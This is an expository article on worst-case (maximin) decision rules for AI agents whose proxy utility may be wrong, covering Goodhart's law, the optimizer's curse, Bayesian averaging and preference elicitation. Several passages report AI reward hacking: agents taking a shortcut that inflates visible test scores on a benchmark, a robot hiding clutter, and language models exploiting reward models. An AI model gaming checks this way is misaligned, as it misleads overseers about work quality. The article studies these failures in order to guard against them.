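# Minimax decision rules for an AI agent whose utility function may be wrong

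## The problem of acting on a utility function that may be wrong

A minimax decision rule is a way of choosing under uncertainty that ranks each option by its worst possible result and selects the one whose worst result is least bad. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) traces the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 treated a statistical decision as a game against Nature. Economists and control engineers later developed their own versions. In AI safety, the uncertainty is about the goal itself. Designers give an AI agent a numerical objective that only approximates what they want, and the agent must act even though neither it nor the designers can say exactly where the approximation fails.

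### Actions, policies and expected utility

An action is anything the agent can choose to do, such as placing a trade, submitting code or doing nothing. A utility function assigns each action a number, with higher numbers for better actions. Most actions have uncertain results, so the number is a probability-weighted average over outcomes. For example, a trade that gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 5 with probability 0.4 has utility 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.

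A policy, p, is a probability distribution over actions from which the agent draws the one it takes. Its expected utility is the average

E_p[U] = Σ p(a) U(a),

where the sum runs over all actions a. A pure policy puts all the probability on one action. An agent that simply maximises expected utility never needs to randomise, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Under several worst-case rules that is no longer true.

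On the standard account of rational choice, which goes back to axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. The account presupposes that the utilities are right. For an AI agent there are two utility functions to keep apart. The proxy utility, U, is the one the agent has, whether its designers wrote it down or the agent learned it from data. The true utility, V, is what the designers actually want, and they know it only in part. The difference,

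C(a) = U(a) − V(a),

is the hidden loss of an action, the amount by which the proxy overrates it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe a household robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter and might therefore hide things in the wrong cabinets or under tables. If hiding things has proxy utility 9 and true utility 2, its hidden loss is 7.

Machine learning usually relies on proxies of this kind. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and unit tests as a proxy for working code.

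### Why a maximiser finds the errors

If the proxy omits something the designers care about, an agent that values only what the proxy measures will sacrifice the omitted thing whenever doing so increases the proxy even slightly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes this problem in a model where the goods people care about compete for limited resources. One example is a content-recommendation system with four goods: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four goods, and because users' attention is finite, the sum of the goods' squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only advertising revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

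Suppose no good can fall below zero and the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so true utility is 16. Moving resources toward the two counted goods helps at first, and true utility reaches its maximum of 20 when all four goods are at 5. But the proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the agent keeps moving resources. It stops when the counted goods are at about 7.07 each and the omitted goods are at zero. The proxy and true utility are then both about 14.1, so true utility is lower than at the start.

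Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process converges, every good omitted from the agent's utility function ends at its minimum. If an omitted good were above its minimum, the agent could lower it and spend the freed resources on a good that the function includes. The minimum may be tolerable, however. They need further conditions, including that an omitted good can fall far enough, to prove the stronger result that optimisation eventually pushes true utility below any given level. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has remarked that optimisers often set unconstrained variables to extreme values. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* similarly says that this is less obviously true when the agent only needs to bring the variables in its utility function to ordinary values.

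The general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law, usually stated as: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A proxy can closely match true utility across ordinary actions and still be wrong about the actions it ranks highest. For example, an agent might have 1,000 available actions. For 999 of them the proxy is exactly right, with utilities spread evenly from 0 to 10. The remaining action has proxy utility 11 and true utility −100, a hidden loss of 111. If actions are drawn uniformly at random, the correlation between proxy and true utility is about 0.6 and the average hidden loss is only 0.111, but an agent that maximises the proxy will always choose the bad action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation under a reference distribution does not show that maximising the proxy maximises the target.

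Not every proxy turns harmful. An action can reach a high U through a high V or a high C, and the result depends on which is more common among the top-scoring actions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the strength of the Goodhart effect depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, that is, on how often very large errors occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak regime, in which the correlation between goal and measure among high-scoring options shrinks toward zero and further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong regime, in which the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm. Even when errors average out to zero, the option that wins a search is overrated on average, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

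For example, *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven current AI agents data-modelling tasks with an optional shortcut that raised the visible test score but failed on hidden data. AI judges found that the agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Those models date from early 2026, and the newest ones cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a different benchmark.

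Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed, flawed objective over outcomes causes catastrophe. Their example is a coding agent working on the software of an energy grid. If it acted at random, it could hardly get a change accepted, let alone cause an outage. They also prove that, under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount yields outcomes that are valuable as well as safe. There may therefore be useful policies between ignoring the flawed objective and maximising it, and the practical question is how to choose one.

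### The adversary, its budget and the guarantee

To choose well, the agent needs some statement about how wrong U can be. One kind of statement starts from a reference distribution, D: a distribution over actions that the designers assume to be tolerably safe, for example the actions a human would take in the same position. Designers often have evidence about how the proxy performs on ordinary behaviour, because people have seen its results. About actions that nobody has tried they have much less. So they may be willing to assert a limit on the average hidden loss under D,

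E_D[C] = Σ D(a) C(a) ≤ k,

without asserting a limit for any single action. The number k is the budget.

A limit on the average hidden loss does not specify which actions carry that loss, and how much this matters depends on which actions the agent chooses. The density ratio p(a)/D(a) is how many times more likely action a is under the policy than under the reference distribution. In the example with 1,000 actions, the maximiser's density ratio on the bad action is 1,000, so an average hidden loss of 0.111 under D becomes 111 under the maximiser's policy.

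Now imagine an opponent, the adversary, who sees the policy p and then picks the true utility function that hurts the agent most. The adversary does not see which action the agent will draw, and must stay within the budget. Picking V amounts to picking hidden losses, so the worst the adversary can do to a policy is

G(p) = min E_p[U − C], over all C with C(a) ≥ 0 for every action and E_D[C] ≤ k.

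The guarantee G(p) of a policy p is the lowest expected true utility it can get across all the choices the adversary is allowed. The maximin rule selects the policy with the highest guarantee.

The budget is of little use unless hidden losses are required to be non-negative. Without that requirement, the adversary could make some actions far better than the proxy indicates and use that surplus to offset unlimited losses on actions the policy favours. The average loss under D would stay below k, but the guarantee of every policy except D would fall to minus infinity. Bounding the average size of the error in either direction instead leads to the same minimax problem, because the adversary gains nothing by using budget to make an action better than the proxy indicates.

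"Maximin" and "minimax" are two names for one rule. Economists tend to count utilities and maximise the minimum, statisticians to count losses and minimise the maximum. If the loss is −V, then

min over p of max over V of E_p[−V] = −(max over p of min over V of E_p[V]),

and the same policies solve both sides. Adding a fixed constant to the loss changes nothing either. Regret is different, because it measures the shortfall from the best that was achievable under each V, and that benchmark moves as V changes. Minimising the largest regret is therefore a separate rule and can select a different policy.

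The adversary is a device for proving guarantees. If a policy has a guarantee of 3, its expected true utility is at least 3 for every V within the stated limits, so nobody needs to know which V is correct. Designers can use an adversary without expecting to face one, just as an engineer can design a bridge to hold the heaviest permitted lorry on every metre of the deck without expecting that traffic. However, the true V must lie within the limits. If the average hidden loss under D is really 5 and the designers wrote down 1, the guarantee does not apply.

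Watson and Holmes object that Wald's rule treats every situation with extreme pessimism, since the imagined opponent reacts to the decision-maker's choice regardless of the evidence about which states are plausible. This objection is decisive against an unlimited opponent, because if any V is possible, every policy's guaranteed value is minus infinity and the rule cannot rank them. Limiting the opponent to a budget lets the rule take evidence into account. When k = 0, the opponent can do nothing and the maximin rule is ordinary maximisation of U. The rule grows more cautious only as the designers admit larger errors. Some pessimism also suits this problem, because a maximiser that searches for high values of U also searches for high values of C, so it can choose a policy with the worst errors even when nothing is working against it.

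### Three states of knowledge

How an agent should guard against error depends on what it knows about V. The robot's designers might think it 70% likely that the owner wants things back where they belong and 30% likely that a clear floor is enough, which gives them a probability distribution over utility functions. Marklund and colleagues model the true reward this way, as a random variable unknown to the agent. With such a distribution, the agent can average over the possible utility functions, and Savage's account applies without change.

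The designers may have only a bare set of utility functions the owner might hold, with no basis for assigning probabilities to them. The Ellsberg paradox shows why one might treat this case differently from one with known probabilities. One urn holds exactly 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. A prize for drawing red has the same expected value from either urn under any prior that favours neither colour, yet people often prefer the urn whose contents they know. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a theory in which the decision-maker holds a set of probability distributions and scores each action by its expected utility under the least favourable one. The theory reduces to ordinary averaging if the set has one member, and to Wald's rule for a bare set if it contains every possible distribution.

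In the remaining case, the designers have no list of candidates, only a proxy U and a bound on its error. These still define a set, which contains every V that never exceeds U and falls short of it by at most k on average under D, so the worst-case rule still applies. Unlike most hand-written lists of candidates, this set has a simple shape, and it ties the possible harm directly to how far the policy departs from D.

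### An example with ten actions

A small case is enough to compare the rules. An agent has ten actions, numbered 1 to 10, and the proxy utility of each equals its number. The reference distribution gives each action probability 0.1. The agent chooses its own probability distribution over the actions. The adversary chooses a nonnegative hidden loss for each action. The unweighted average of these losses is at most k, so their total is at most 10k. With k = 1, the adversary could take 1 from every action, take 10 from a single action, or divide a total of up to 10 among the actions in any other way.

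Imitation, which means drawing actions from D itself, has an expected proxy utility of 5.5. Always choosing action 10 has an expected proxy utility of 10. The adversary can reduce both figures, and the problem is to find the policy, among these two and everything between them, with the highest utility after that reduction.

Averaging assigns a probability to each candidate utility function and maximises the weighted mean. The maximin rule uses no probabilities and selects the policy that does best under the allowed utility function that is worst for it. Gamma-minimax applies the same worst-case test to a set of prior distributions, called Gamma. In a contamination model, a stated belief or utility function is right with weight 1 − ε, and the remaining weight ε could be on anything. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest shortfall from the best achievable utility is smallest. A q-quantilizer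 ranks actions by the agent's utility function U and draws at random from the top fraction q, according to a reference distribution D. An agent with a departure penalty maximises U minus a penalty that grows as its policy p moves away from D. The penalty is often proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average under p of the logarithm of the density ratio p/D.

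## Averaging over candidate utility functions and maximising

The most conservative response to a doubtful utility function is to keep the existing theory of choice. The agent does not know what the designers want, but probability theory already deals with unknown facts. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the candidate utility functions that expresses its beliefs before further evidence. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives and takes the action with the highest average utility. Watson and Holmes point out that, on a strict Bayesian view, robustness is then not a separate problem.

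If the agent's probabilities are right, no other rule yields more true utility on average. A worst-case rule gives up some of that average to guard against cases the agent believes to be rare. Averaging also accounts for disasters. A 1% chance of a utility of −10,000 lowers an action's average by 100, which is enough to rule out most actions.

### Why a prior acts like its mean

Suppose the candidates are V₁, …, Vₙ, with probabilities w₁, …, wₙ. The expected true utility of a policy p is

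Σᵢ wᵢ Σₐ p(a) Vᵢ(a) = Σₐ p(a) Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ(a) = E_p[V̄], where V̄(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ(a).

The mean V̄ is itself a utility function, so an agent with nothing more to learn behaves exactly as if it were certain that V̄ was correct. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that planning for the average therefore ignores how uncertain the agent is. An action certain to be worth 5 gets the same score as one equally likely to be worth 105 or −95.

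Suppose there is a 70% chance that the household robot's owner wants things back in place and a 30% chance that a clear floor is enough. Putting things away is worth 8 in the first case and 6 in the second, while hiding them is worth 0 in the first and 9 in the second. The weighted averages are 7.4 for putting things away and 2.7 for hiding them, so the robot puts things away.

In the example with ten actions, the agent needs a prior over hidden losses. If it believes that one action carries the whole loss of 10 and that all ten are equally likely to be the one, each action loses 1 on average, and the agent chooses action 10, with an expected true utility of 9. If it instead gives action 10 a one-half probability of carrying the loss and divides the rest equally among the other nine, action 10 has an expected true utility of 5 and action 9 about 8.4, so it chooses action 9. In both cases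 a single action has the highest expected utility, so the agent has no reason to randomise.

The candidates must also share a scale. Adding 100 to every value of one candidate changes no decision, but multiplying its values by 10 gives it ten times the weight in the average. Someone has to decide how much a tidy cupboard matters under one candidate compared with a clear floor under another, and Savage's axioms do not determine this.

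### The optimizer's curse

If maximising an average is correct, something else must explain why agents that maximise a proxy fail. Bayesians attribute these failures to the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described for decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The curse is that the option with the highest estimate is overrated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

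Let a be the action with the highest estimate and b the action that is truly best. The estimate for a is never below the estimate for b. Since the estimates are unbiased, the average estimate for b equals b's true value, which is at least as high as a's true value. So the estimate for a is, on average, at least as high as a's true value, and normally higher.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the average disappointment when every option is truly worth 0 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. It is about 0.85 with three options and about 2 with 30. Disappointment shrinks when the true values lie further apart, because errors then less often change which option ranks first. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed their simulated figures for options with different true values, but disappointment still shrank as those values spread out.

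Their remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence. An analyst puts a prior on the true values, describes how accurate the estimates are, and ranks the options by posterior mean, which is the expected true value given the estimates. If true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an estimate has an independent normal error with variance s², then

posterior mean = estimate / (1 + s²).

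An action estimated at 10 with error variance 9 has a posterior mean of 10/10 = 1. An action estimated at 4 with error variance 1 has a posterior mean of 4/2 = 2. The agent should choose the second action, even though its estimate is lower.

After this correction, the agent should expect no disappointment, because the posterior mean is the expected true value given everything the agent saw, including that this action ranked highest. If all the errors have the same variance and all the actions share a prior, the correction shrinks every estimate by the same factor, which lowers the agent's forecast without changing its choice. The choice changes only when some estimates are less reliable than others.

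On this view, over-optimisation comes from failing to discount estimates, not from maximising itself. The *AISC team report*, written in 2023 by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, illustrates this with a simulation in which the proxy is more reliable for some actions than for others. Expected true utility was highest for actions with moderately high proxy scores. At very high scores it fell back towards the prior mean, because an extreme score was mostly a sign of a large error. An agent that maximised expected true utility would therefore pass over the top-scoring actions without needing a separate rule for caution.

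### Getting a posterior from the proxy

To discount a proxy, the agent needs beliefs about how the proxy might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design, which bases these beliefs on how designers work. Designers usually write a reward function (the machine-learning term for a utility function given to an agent) with certain training situations in mind and adjust it until it produces good behaviour there. The reward function is therefore evidence about what they want in those situations, but much weaker evidence about what they want in others.

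The method assumes that designers are more likely to choose a proxy U if it leads to behaviour with high true utility in training:

P(U | V) ∝ exp(β × expected true utility, under V, of the behaviour U produces in training).

The number β measures how good the designers are at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule gives P(V | U) ∝ P(U | V) P(V). For example, suppose β = 1 and the designers could choose between two proxies. Under candidate V₁, the first proxy leads to training behaviour worth 3 and the second to behaviour worth 1. Under V₂, both lead to behaviour worth 2. Designers who wanted V₁ would pick the first proxy with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88, and designers who wanted V₂ would pick it half the time. If the two candidates have equal prior probability and the agent receives the first proxy, the probability of V₁ rises from 0.5 to about 0.64.

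Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and she trains it on maps of dirt and grass. The test maps are 5% lava, which she forgot to consider. Since lava never appears in training, her choice of proxy would have been equally good whatever she thought of lava, so the agent's posterior about lava is the same as its prior. A robot that took the proxy literally often drove into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it.

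The robot was careful because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it plan for the worst of a set of reward functions sampled from the posterior. If lava is equally likely to be good or bad under the prior, its mean value is 0, and an agent that averages will cross it to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot planning for the worst case would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. An averaging agent can show similar caution, but only if unfamiliar things are bad on average under its prior. For example, if a new kind of terrain has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of reducing utility by 100, the expected loss is 10, and the agent will accept any detour that reduces utility by less than that.

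In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each training environment. The method combines these proxies into a single posterior, and the robot plans with the posterior's mean.

### The value of asking

The reduction to a mean holds only when the agent has nothing more to learn. Suppose the household robot can ask the owner which candidate is right before it acts. It will then put things away if the owner wants them in their places, for a utility of 8, and hide them if a clear floor is enough, for a utility of 9. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 = 8.3, compared with 7.4 if it acts at once. A truthful answer raises expected utility by 0.9, so the robot should ask if asking lowers utility by less than that. A robot that was certain of V̄ would also expect 7.4 from acting at once, but it would have no reason to ask.

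The catastrophe results of Marklund and colleagues cover a proxy that is exactly the mean of V given everything the designers communicated. Under their conditions, a capable agent that maximises this proxy still causes catastrophe unless the designers supplied a prohibitive amount of information. However, the proxy in their model is fixed before the agent learns about its environment, which can also contain evidence about what people want. An agent with correct beliefs that kept updating on this evidence could not do worse on average than the best uninformed policy, because it could still follow that policy and would abandon it only for something better in expectation. Marklund and colleagues suggest continued learning as a way to avoid catastrophe. Designers can react to what the agent does, and the agent can ask them about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about their wishes directly from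 the environment.

### Reward uncertainty in language models

Recent work applies these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model, which is the proxy, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the discount into the reward model. They represent a reward as a sum of non-negative factors and use priors under which few factors are active, so accidental cues such as response length tend to drop out. With a small Gemma model and 40,000 training comparisons, the method raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 68.8% to 74.2%. On a test set in which the worse responses were deliberately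 longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123. When they selected the best of many responses, increasing the selection pressure led to reward hacking with the standard reward model, but their model's scores continued to track those of a stronger reward model that stood in for true utility. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the discount later, by weakening the agent's learning updates where the reward is likely to be badly wrong.

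Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that "Bayesian" can mean more than one thing here. They replace each reward score with a probability distribution over rewards and ask which single number training should use. One Bayesian derivation treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response with reward r is optimal, where β is now the strength of the penalty for departing from a reference policy. Averaging that probability gives more weight to possible high rewards than to low ones, so uncertainty raises the score. For a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 4, and β = 1, the score is 7. A derivation with an adversary gives 3. Plain expected utility gives 5, since it averages the reward itself. An agent that scores a response higher because its reward is uncertain is therefore not following the expected-utility rule described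 in this section.

Hahami and colleagues also stress that a measure of uncertainty helps only if it tracks the reward model's real errors. Developers often estimate the variance from how much several reward models disagree, and with five models the typical error of that estimate is about 71%. The models may also share mistakes, so they can agree when they are all wrong.

### When the prior is wrong

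All of this assumes that the agent's beliefs are good. Watson and Holmes quote Bruno de Finetti and Savage, two founders of modern Bayesian statistics, conceding that personal probabilities are vague. A vague or mistaken prior may be dangerous in an agent that searches hard. Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) argues that a weighted mixture of somewhat wrong utility functions is itself a somewhat wrong utility function. If maximising the original proxy was dangerous, maximising the mixture isn't obviously safe.

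The problem can return if the agent misjudges how reliable its estimates are. In the normal example, suppose it believes that the action estimated at 10 has error variance 1, when the variance is actually 9. It then computes a posterior mean of 5 and chooses that action, whose expected true value is still 1. With thousands of actions available, a maximiser will tend to find the ones whose unreliability it has underestimated. The *AISC team report* describes this as Goodhart's law at a higher level, with the agent's approximate beliefs as the new proxy. It adds that the best actions often lie far from anything for which the designers have data, so the agent has to rely most on its prior there. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports the concern for language models, finding that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in the reward model's scores for the best responses. With such errors, light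 optimisation can look acceptable, but performance collapses as optimisation increases.

The prior may also assign the true utility function zero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by likelihoods, so a candidate that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021) note in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* that methods which use people's decisions to infer a utility function from a chosen class have no guarantee if the true function lies outside that class.

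A positive weight on the true utility function is also not enough to ensure that the agent takes it into account. Suppose the true function and four wrong ones each have probability 0.2. A moderate action has utility 5 under all five. An extreme action has utility −30 under the true function and 15 under each of the others, so its average is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 15 = 6, and the agent chooses it over the moderate action. Demski roughly estimates that the true function needs a weight above one half to guarantee that the agent considers it at all.

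Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, replied that designers often know more than such examples assume. If they know that human values are fragile, so that losing any one important thing is a disaster, they should include this in the prior. In the example, if the true function rates the extreme action at −300, the action's average drops to −48 and the agent rejects it. Armstrong also proposed defining the true utility function as the output of a specified process for working out human preferences, which guarantees that it is among the candidates. Demski agreed that such extra information helps but doubted that it solves the problem completely. He also thought that plausible candidates would tend to overlap because they were learned from the same data, which makes it harder to satisfy most of them while ruining one.

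Parts of the prior can come from data. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and one the blogger published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values from the whole batch of options instead of fixing it in advance. Asking people also helps, although the type of question matters. Bhatia and colleagues make no assumption about the form of the true utility function and let the learner ask people to compare two sets of decisions across k situations at once. For example, a person might say whether it is worse to misread a stop sign or a postbox. The error from not knowing the utilities shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, but the questions become harder to answer as k grows.

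These replies work best where people can check the agent's estimates. An agent can learn from cases it has met to be calibrated, so that its estimates at every level are right on average, but Demski notes that rarely encountered extremes remain a concern. Some statisticians therefore keep the prior but hedge it, for example with a contaminated prior or with conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst fraction of cases.

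Worst-case rules also depend on their inputs, since their guarantees don't hold if the true utility function lies outside the adversary's limits. But averaging requires a sound estimate of the mean true utility of every action the search might reach, including actions nobody has tried, while a budget under D requires only one upper bound on the average hidden loss of behaviour that people can observe.

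## Guarding against the worst utility function in a set

Designers who cannot assign probabilities to the candidate utility functions may still be able to list them, and the maximin rule needs only the list. The guarantee of a policy p is then its lowest expected utility over the set:

G(p) = min E_p[V], over all V in the set.

The Lavaland robot that planned for the worst of several sampled reward functions was following a rule of this kind.

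Suppose an agent has three actions and two candidate utility functions, u₁ = (10, 0, 4) and u₂ = (0, 10, 4), where the numbers are the utilities of actions 1, 2 and 3. Actions 1 and 2 each guarantee only 0 and action 3 guarantees 4, so action 3 is the pure policy with the best worst case. But an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between actions 1 and 2 has an expected utility of 5 under either function. No policy guarantees more, because actions 1 and 2 average 5 over the two functions and action 3 averages 4. Any policy therefore averages at most 5, and its lower expected utility under the two functions cannot exceed that average.

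*Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space* (Cerreia-Vioglio, 2009) explains why someone unsure what outcomes are worth might want to toss a coin. A pessimist expects whichever outcome they pick to turn out to be the bad one, but tossing a coin leaves a chance of getting the good one. This advantage disappears if the adversary can choose the utility function after the coin lands, because the mix then guarantees 0 and action 3 is best. What the designers want does not depend on the agent's coin, so it is reasonable to have the adversary choose before the toss.

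The agent gets the same value if the adversary moves first. Suppose the adversary must announce a probability w for u₁ and 1 − w for u₂, and the agent then maximises the weighted average. The agent gets the largest of 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The adversary minimises this at w = 1/2, which leaves the agent with 5. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two calculations always agree when there are finitely many actions and candidates. The maximin policy is therefore also a best policy for an averaging agent with one particular prior, which statisticians call the least favourable prior. That prior does not determine the policy by itself, because with equal weights action 1, action 2 and every mix of them average 5, while only the even mix guarantees 5 under both u₁ and u₂.

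This rule protects the agent as long as the true utility function is in the set. In the earlier example, four wrong functions outweighed the true one and led an averaging agent to choose the extreme action. A maximin agent chooses the moderate action, and would still do so if the set contained a hundred wrong functions instead of four.

### The candidates must share a scale

In expected utility theory, multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change how it ranks policies. The maximin rule compares levels of utility across functions, so these changes can affect which policy it chooses.

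Adding 10 to every value of u₂ makes it (10, 20, 14). Action 1 now yields 10 under both functions, and no policy can yield more than 10 under u₁, so the agent always takes action 1. Yet u₂ still ranks the three actions as before, and an averaging agent would not have changed its choice.

Multiplying the original u₂ by 10 makes it (0, 100, 40). The maximin policy now takes action 1 with probability 10/11 and action 2 with probability 1/11, which gives 100/11, or about 9.1, under both functions. Mixing actions 1 and 3 guarantees at most about 8.7. An agent that averages the two functions with equal weights would instead always take action 2. Scaling u₂ up reduces its influence under the maximin rule because a function that yields high values seldom gives the lowest value.

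A common remedy is to fix the values of every function at two points. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) does this for sums of money by setting the utility of the smallest sum to 0 and that of the largest to 1. If the designers rescale u₁ and u₂ so that each runs from 0 to 1 over the three actions, the even mix is best again, whatever constants and multipliers they started with.

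But rescaling over the available actions can make the best policy depend on an action the agent will never take. For example, adding a fourth action worth 0 under u₁ and −90 under u₂ stretches the range of u₂ from 10 to 100. After rescaling, u₁ is (1, 0, 0.4, 0) and u₂ is (0.9, 1, 0.94, 0), and the best policy takes action 1 with probability 10/11. Rescaling also treats the gap between best and worst as equally important under every candidate. For the household robot, this would mean that a cluttered floor is as bad for an owner who wants clear floors as a misplaced passport is for an owner who wants everything put back.

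Designers who know how the candidates compare should use that knowledge instead of a formula. The problem is smaller if they start from one proxy U and bound its hidden loss, because every V in the set is then already in the units of U.

### The axiomatic case

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the maximin rule for sets of priors from conditions on preferences. In their framework, an act assigns a lottery over prizes to each possible state of the world. Under the independence axiom of standard theory, someone who prefers act f to act g must also prefer a mixture of f and any third act h to the same mixture of g and h.

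The Ellsberg urn shows how this can fail. A bet on red and a bet on blue from the unknown urn seem equally good. But tossing a coin to decide which bet to make wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so mixing the bets removes the uncertainty about the chance of winning. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when h yields the same lottery in every state, since mixing with such an act cannot hedge. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either one. These two axioms, together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and monotonicity, hold exactly when the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. Unless the person is indifferent between all acts, the preferences determine that set uniquely.

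One can apply the theorem to a utility function that may be wrong by treating each candidate function as a state. Hansen and Sargent similarly let utility depend on an unknown parameter in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, and note that this is common in statistics. But the theorem uses the same utility function in every state, so this approach assumes that utilities under different candidates are comparable.

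Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, works with sets of utility functions directly. His decision-maker is unsure what the outcomes are worth and judges each lottery by its lowest expected utility across the set. He gives necessary and sufficient conditions for preferences to have this form, one of which is again a liking for mixtures. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, identify the other key axiom as independence when both lotteries are mixed with the best possible outcome. This axiom holds if every function in the set gives the best outcome the same value B. Mixing a lottery with that outcome then changes its lowest expected utility from m to λm + (1 − λ)B, where λ is the share of the original lottery, and this preserves every ranking. Such agreement about the value of one outcome is a limited form of comparability.

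Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by comparing amounts of money. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure sum that a person considers exactly as good as the lottery. Their decision-maker computes it under every utility function in the set and values the lottery at the smallest:

value of p = min v⁻¹(E_p[v]), over all v in the set.

Adding a constant to the utility function v or multiplying v by a positive number doesn't change the certainty equivalent. Someone might find any certainty equivalent from $3,500 to $4,500 plausible for an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. If they guard against the worst utility function, they would pay at most $3,500 for that gamble.

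The model accounts for a well-known departure from expected utility. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 95 people a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the sure sum. They also offered a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, which divides each chance of winning by four. More than half of the subjects chose the sure 3,000 in the first case and the chance of 4,000 in the second, which no single utility function allows. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce this pattern with a set of only two functions. One values the 80% chance of 4,000 at about 2,904, less than the sure 3,000. The other gives the lowest values in the second choice, 535 for the chance of 4,000 and 530 for the chance of 3,000.

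In *Caution and Reference Effects* (2022), Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva use the same combination of caution and uncertainty about utility to explain loss aversion and the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for a thing they own than they would pay for it.

Certainty equivalents work because everyone agrees that more money is better. The functions u₁ and u₂ rank actions 1 and 2 differently, and the example has no quantity comparable to money. An AI agent can use this method only if the designers find some quantity that affects utility in the same direction under every candidate function.

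The axioms show that someone can follow a worst-case rule and still have coherent preferences. They do not specify which utility functions a designer should put in the set, because the set in the theorems comes from preferences the person already has.

### Building the set from people's answers

Preference robust optimisation builds the set from evidence. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, consider every utility function consistent with the preferences a person has revealed, such as a preference for one lottery over another or a general aversion to risk. The decision-maker takes the option with the best worst case over this set. If a person prefers lottery W to lottery Y, every remaining function must satisfy E[u(W)] ≥ E[u(Y)]. This is a linear inequality in the values of u, so each such preference narrows the set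 while the optimisation stays tractable.

Suppose outcomes are sums of money from 0 to 1, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The person prefers more to less and dislikes risk, so u is increasing and concave, and the designers also assume that its slope never exceeds 2. Then u(0.5) could be anything from 0.5 to 1. An agent must choose between a sure 0.5 and an 80% chance of 1. The lottery has an expected utility of 0.8 under every function, while the sure sum might have a utility of only 0.5, so the agent takes the lottery. If u(0.5) is really 0.9, this caution lowers the person's expected utility by 0.1.

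The agent could instead first ask whether the person would rather have 0.5 for certain or a 75% chance of 1. If the person's u(0.5) is 0.9, they take the sure sum, and the agent learns that u(0.5) is at least 0.75. A second question, with a chance of 87.5%, raises this lower limit to 0.875. The sure sum now guarantees more utility than the original lottery, so the agent chooses it.

Chen and colleagues' method would produce these questions. It finds the sum at which the remaining functions disagree most and picks a probability that halves the range there. They prove that, under certain conditions, the set eventually shrinks to the true utility function, and they know of no such proof for the earlier questioning methods they compare. In their numerical tests, the set also shrank much faster than with those methods. Speed matters because people tire of questions, and too many can make their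 answers less reliable.

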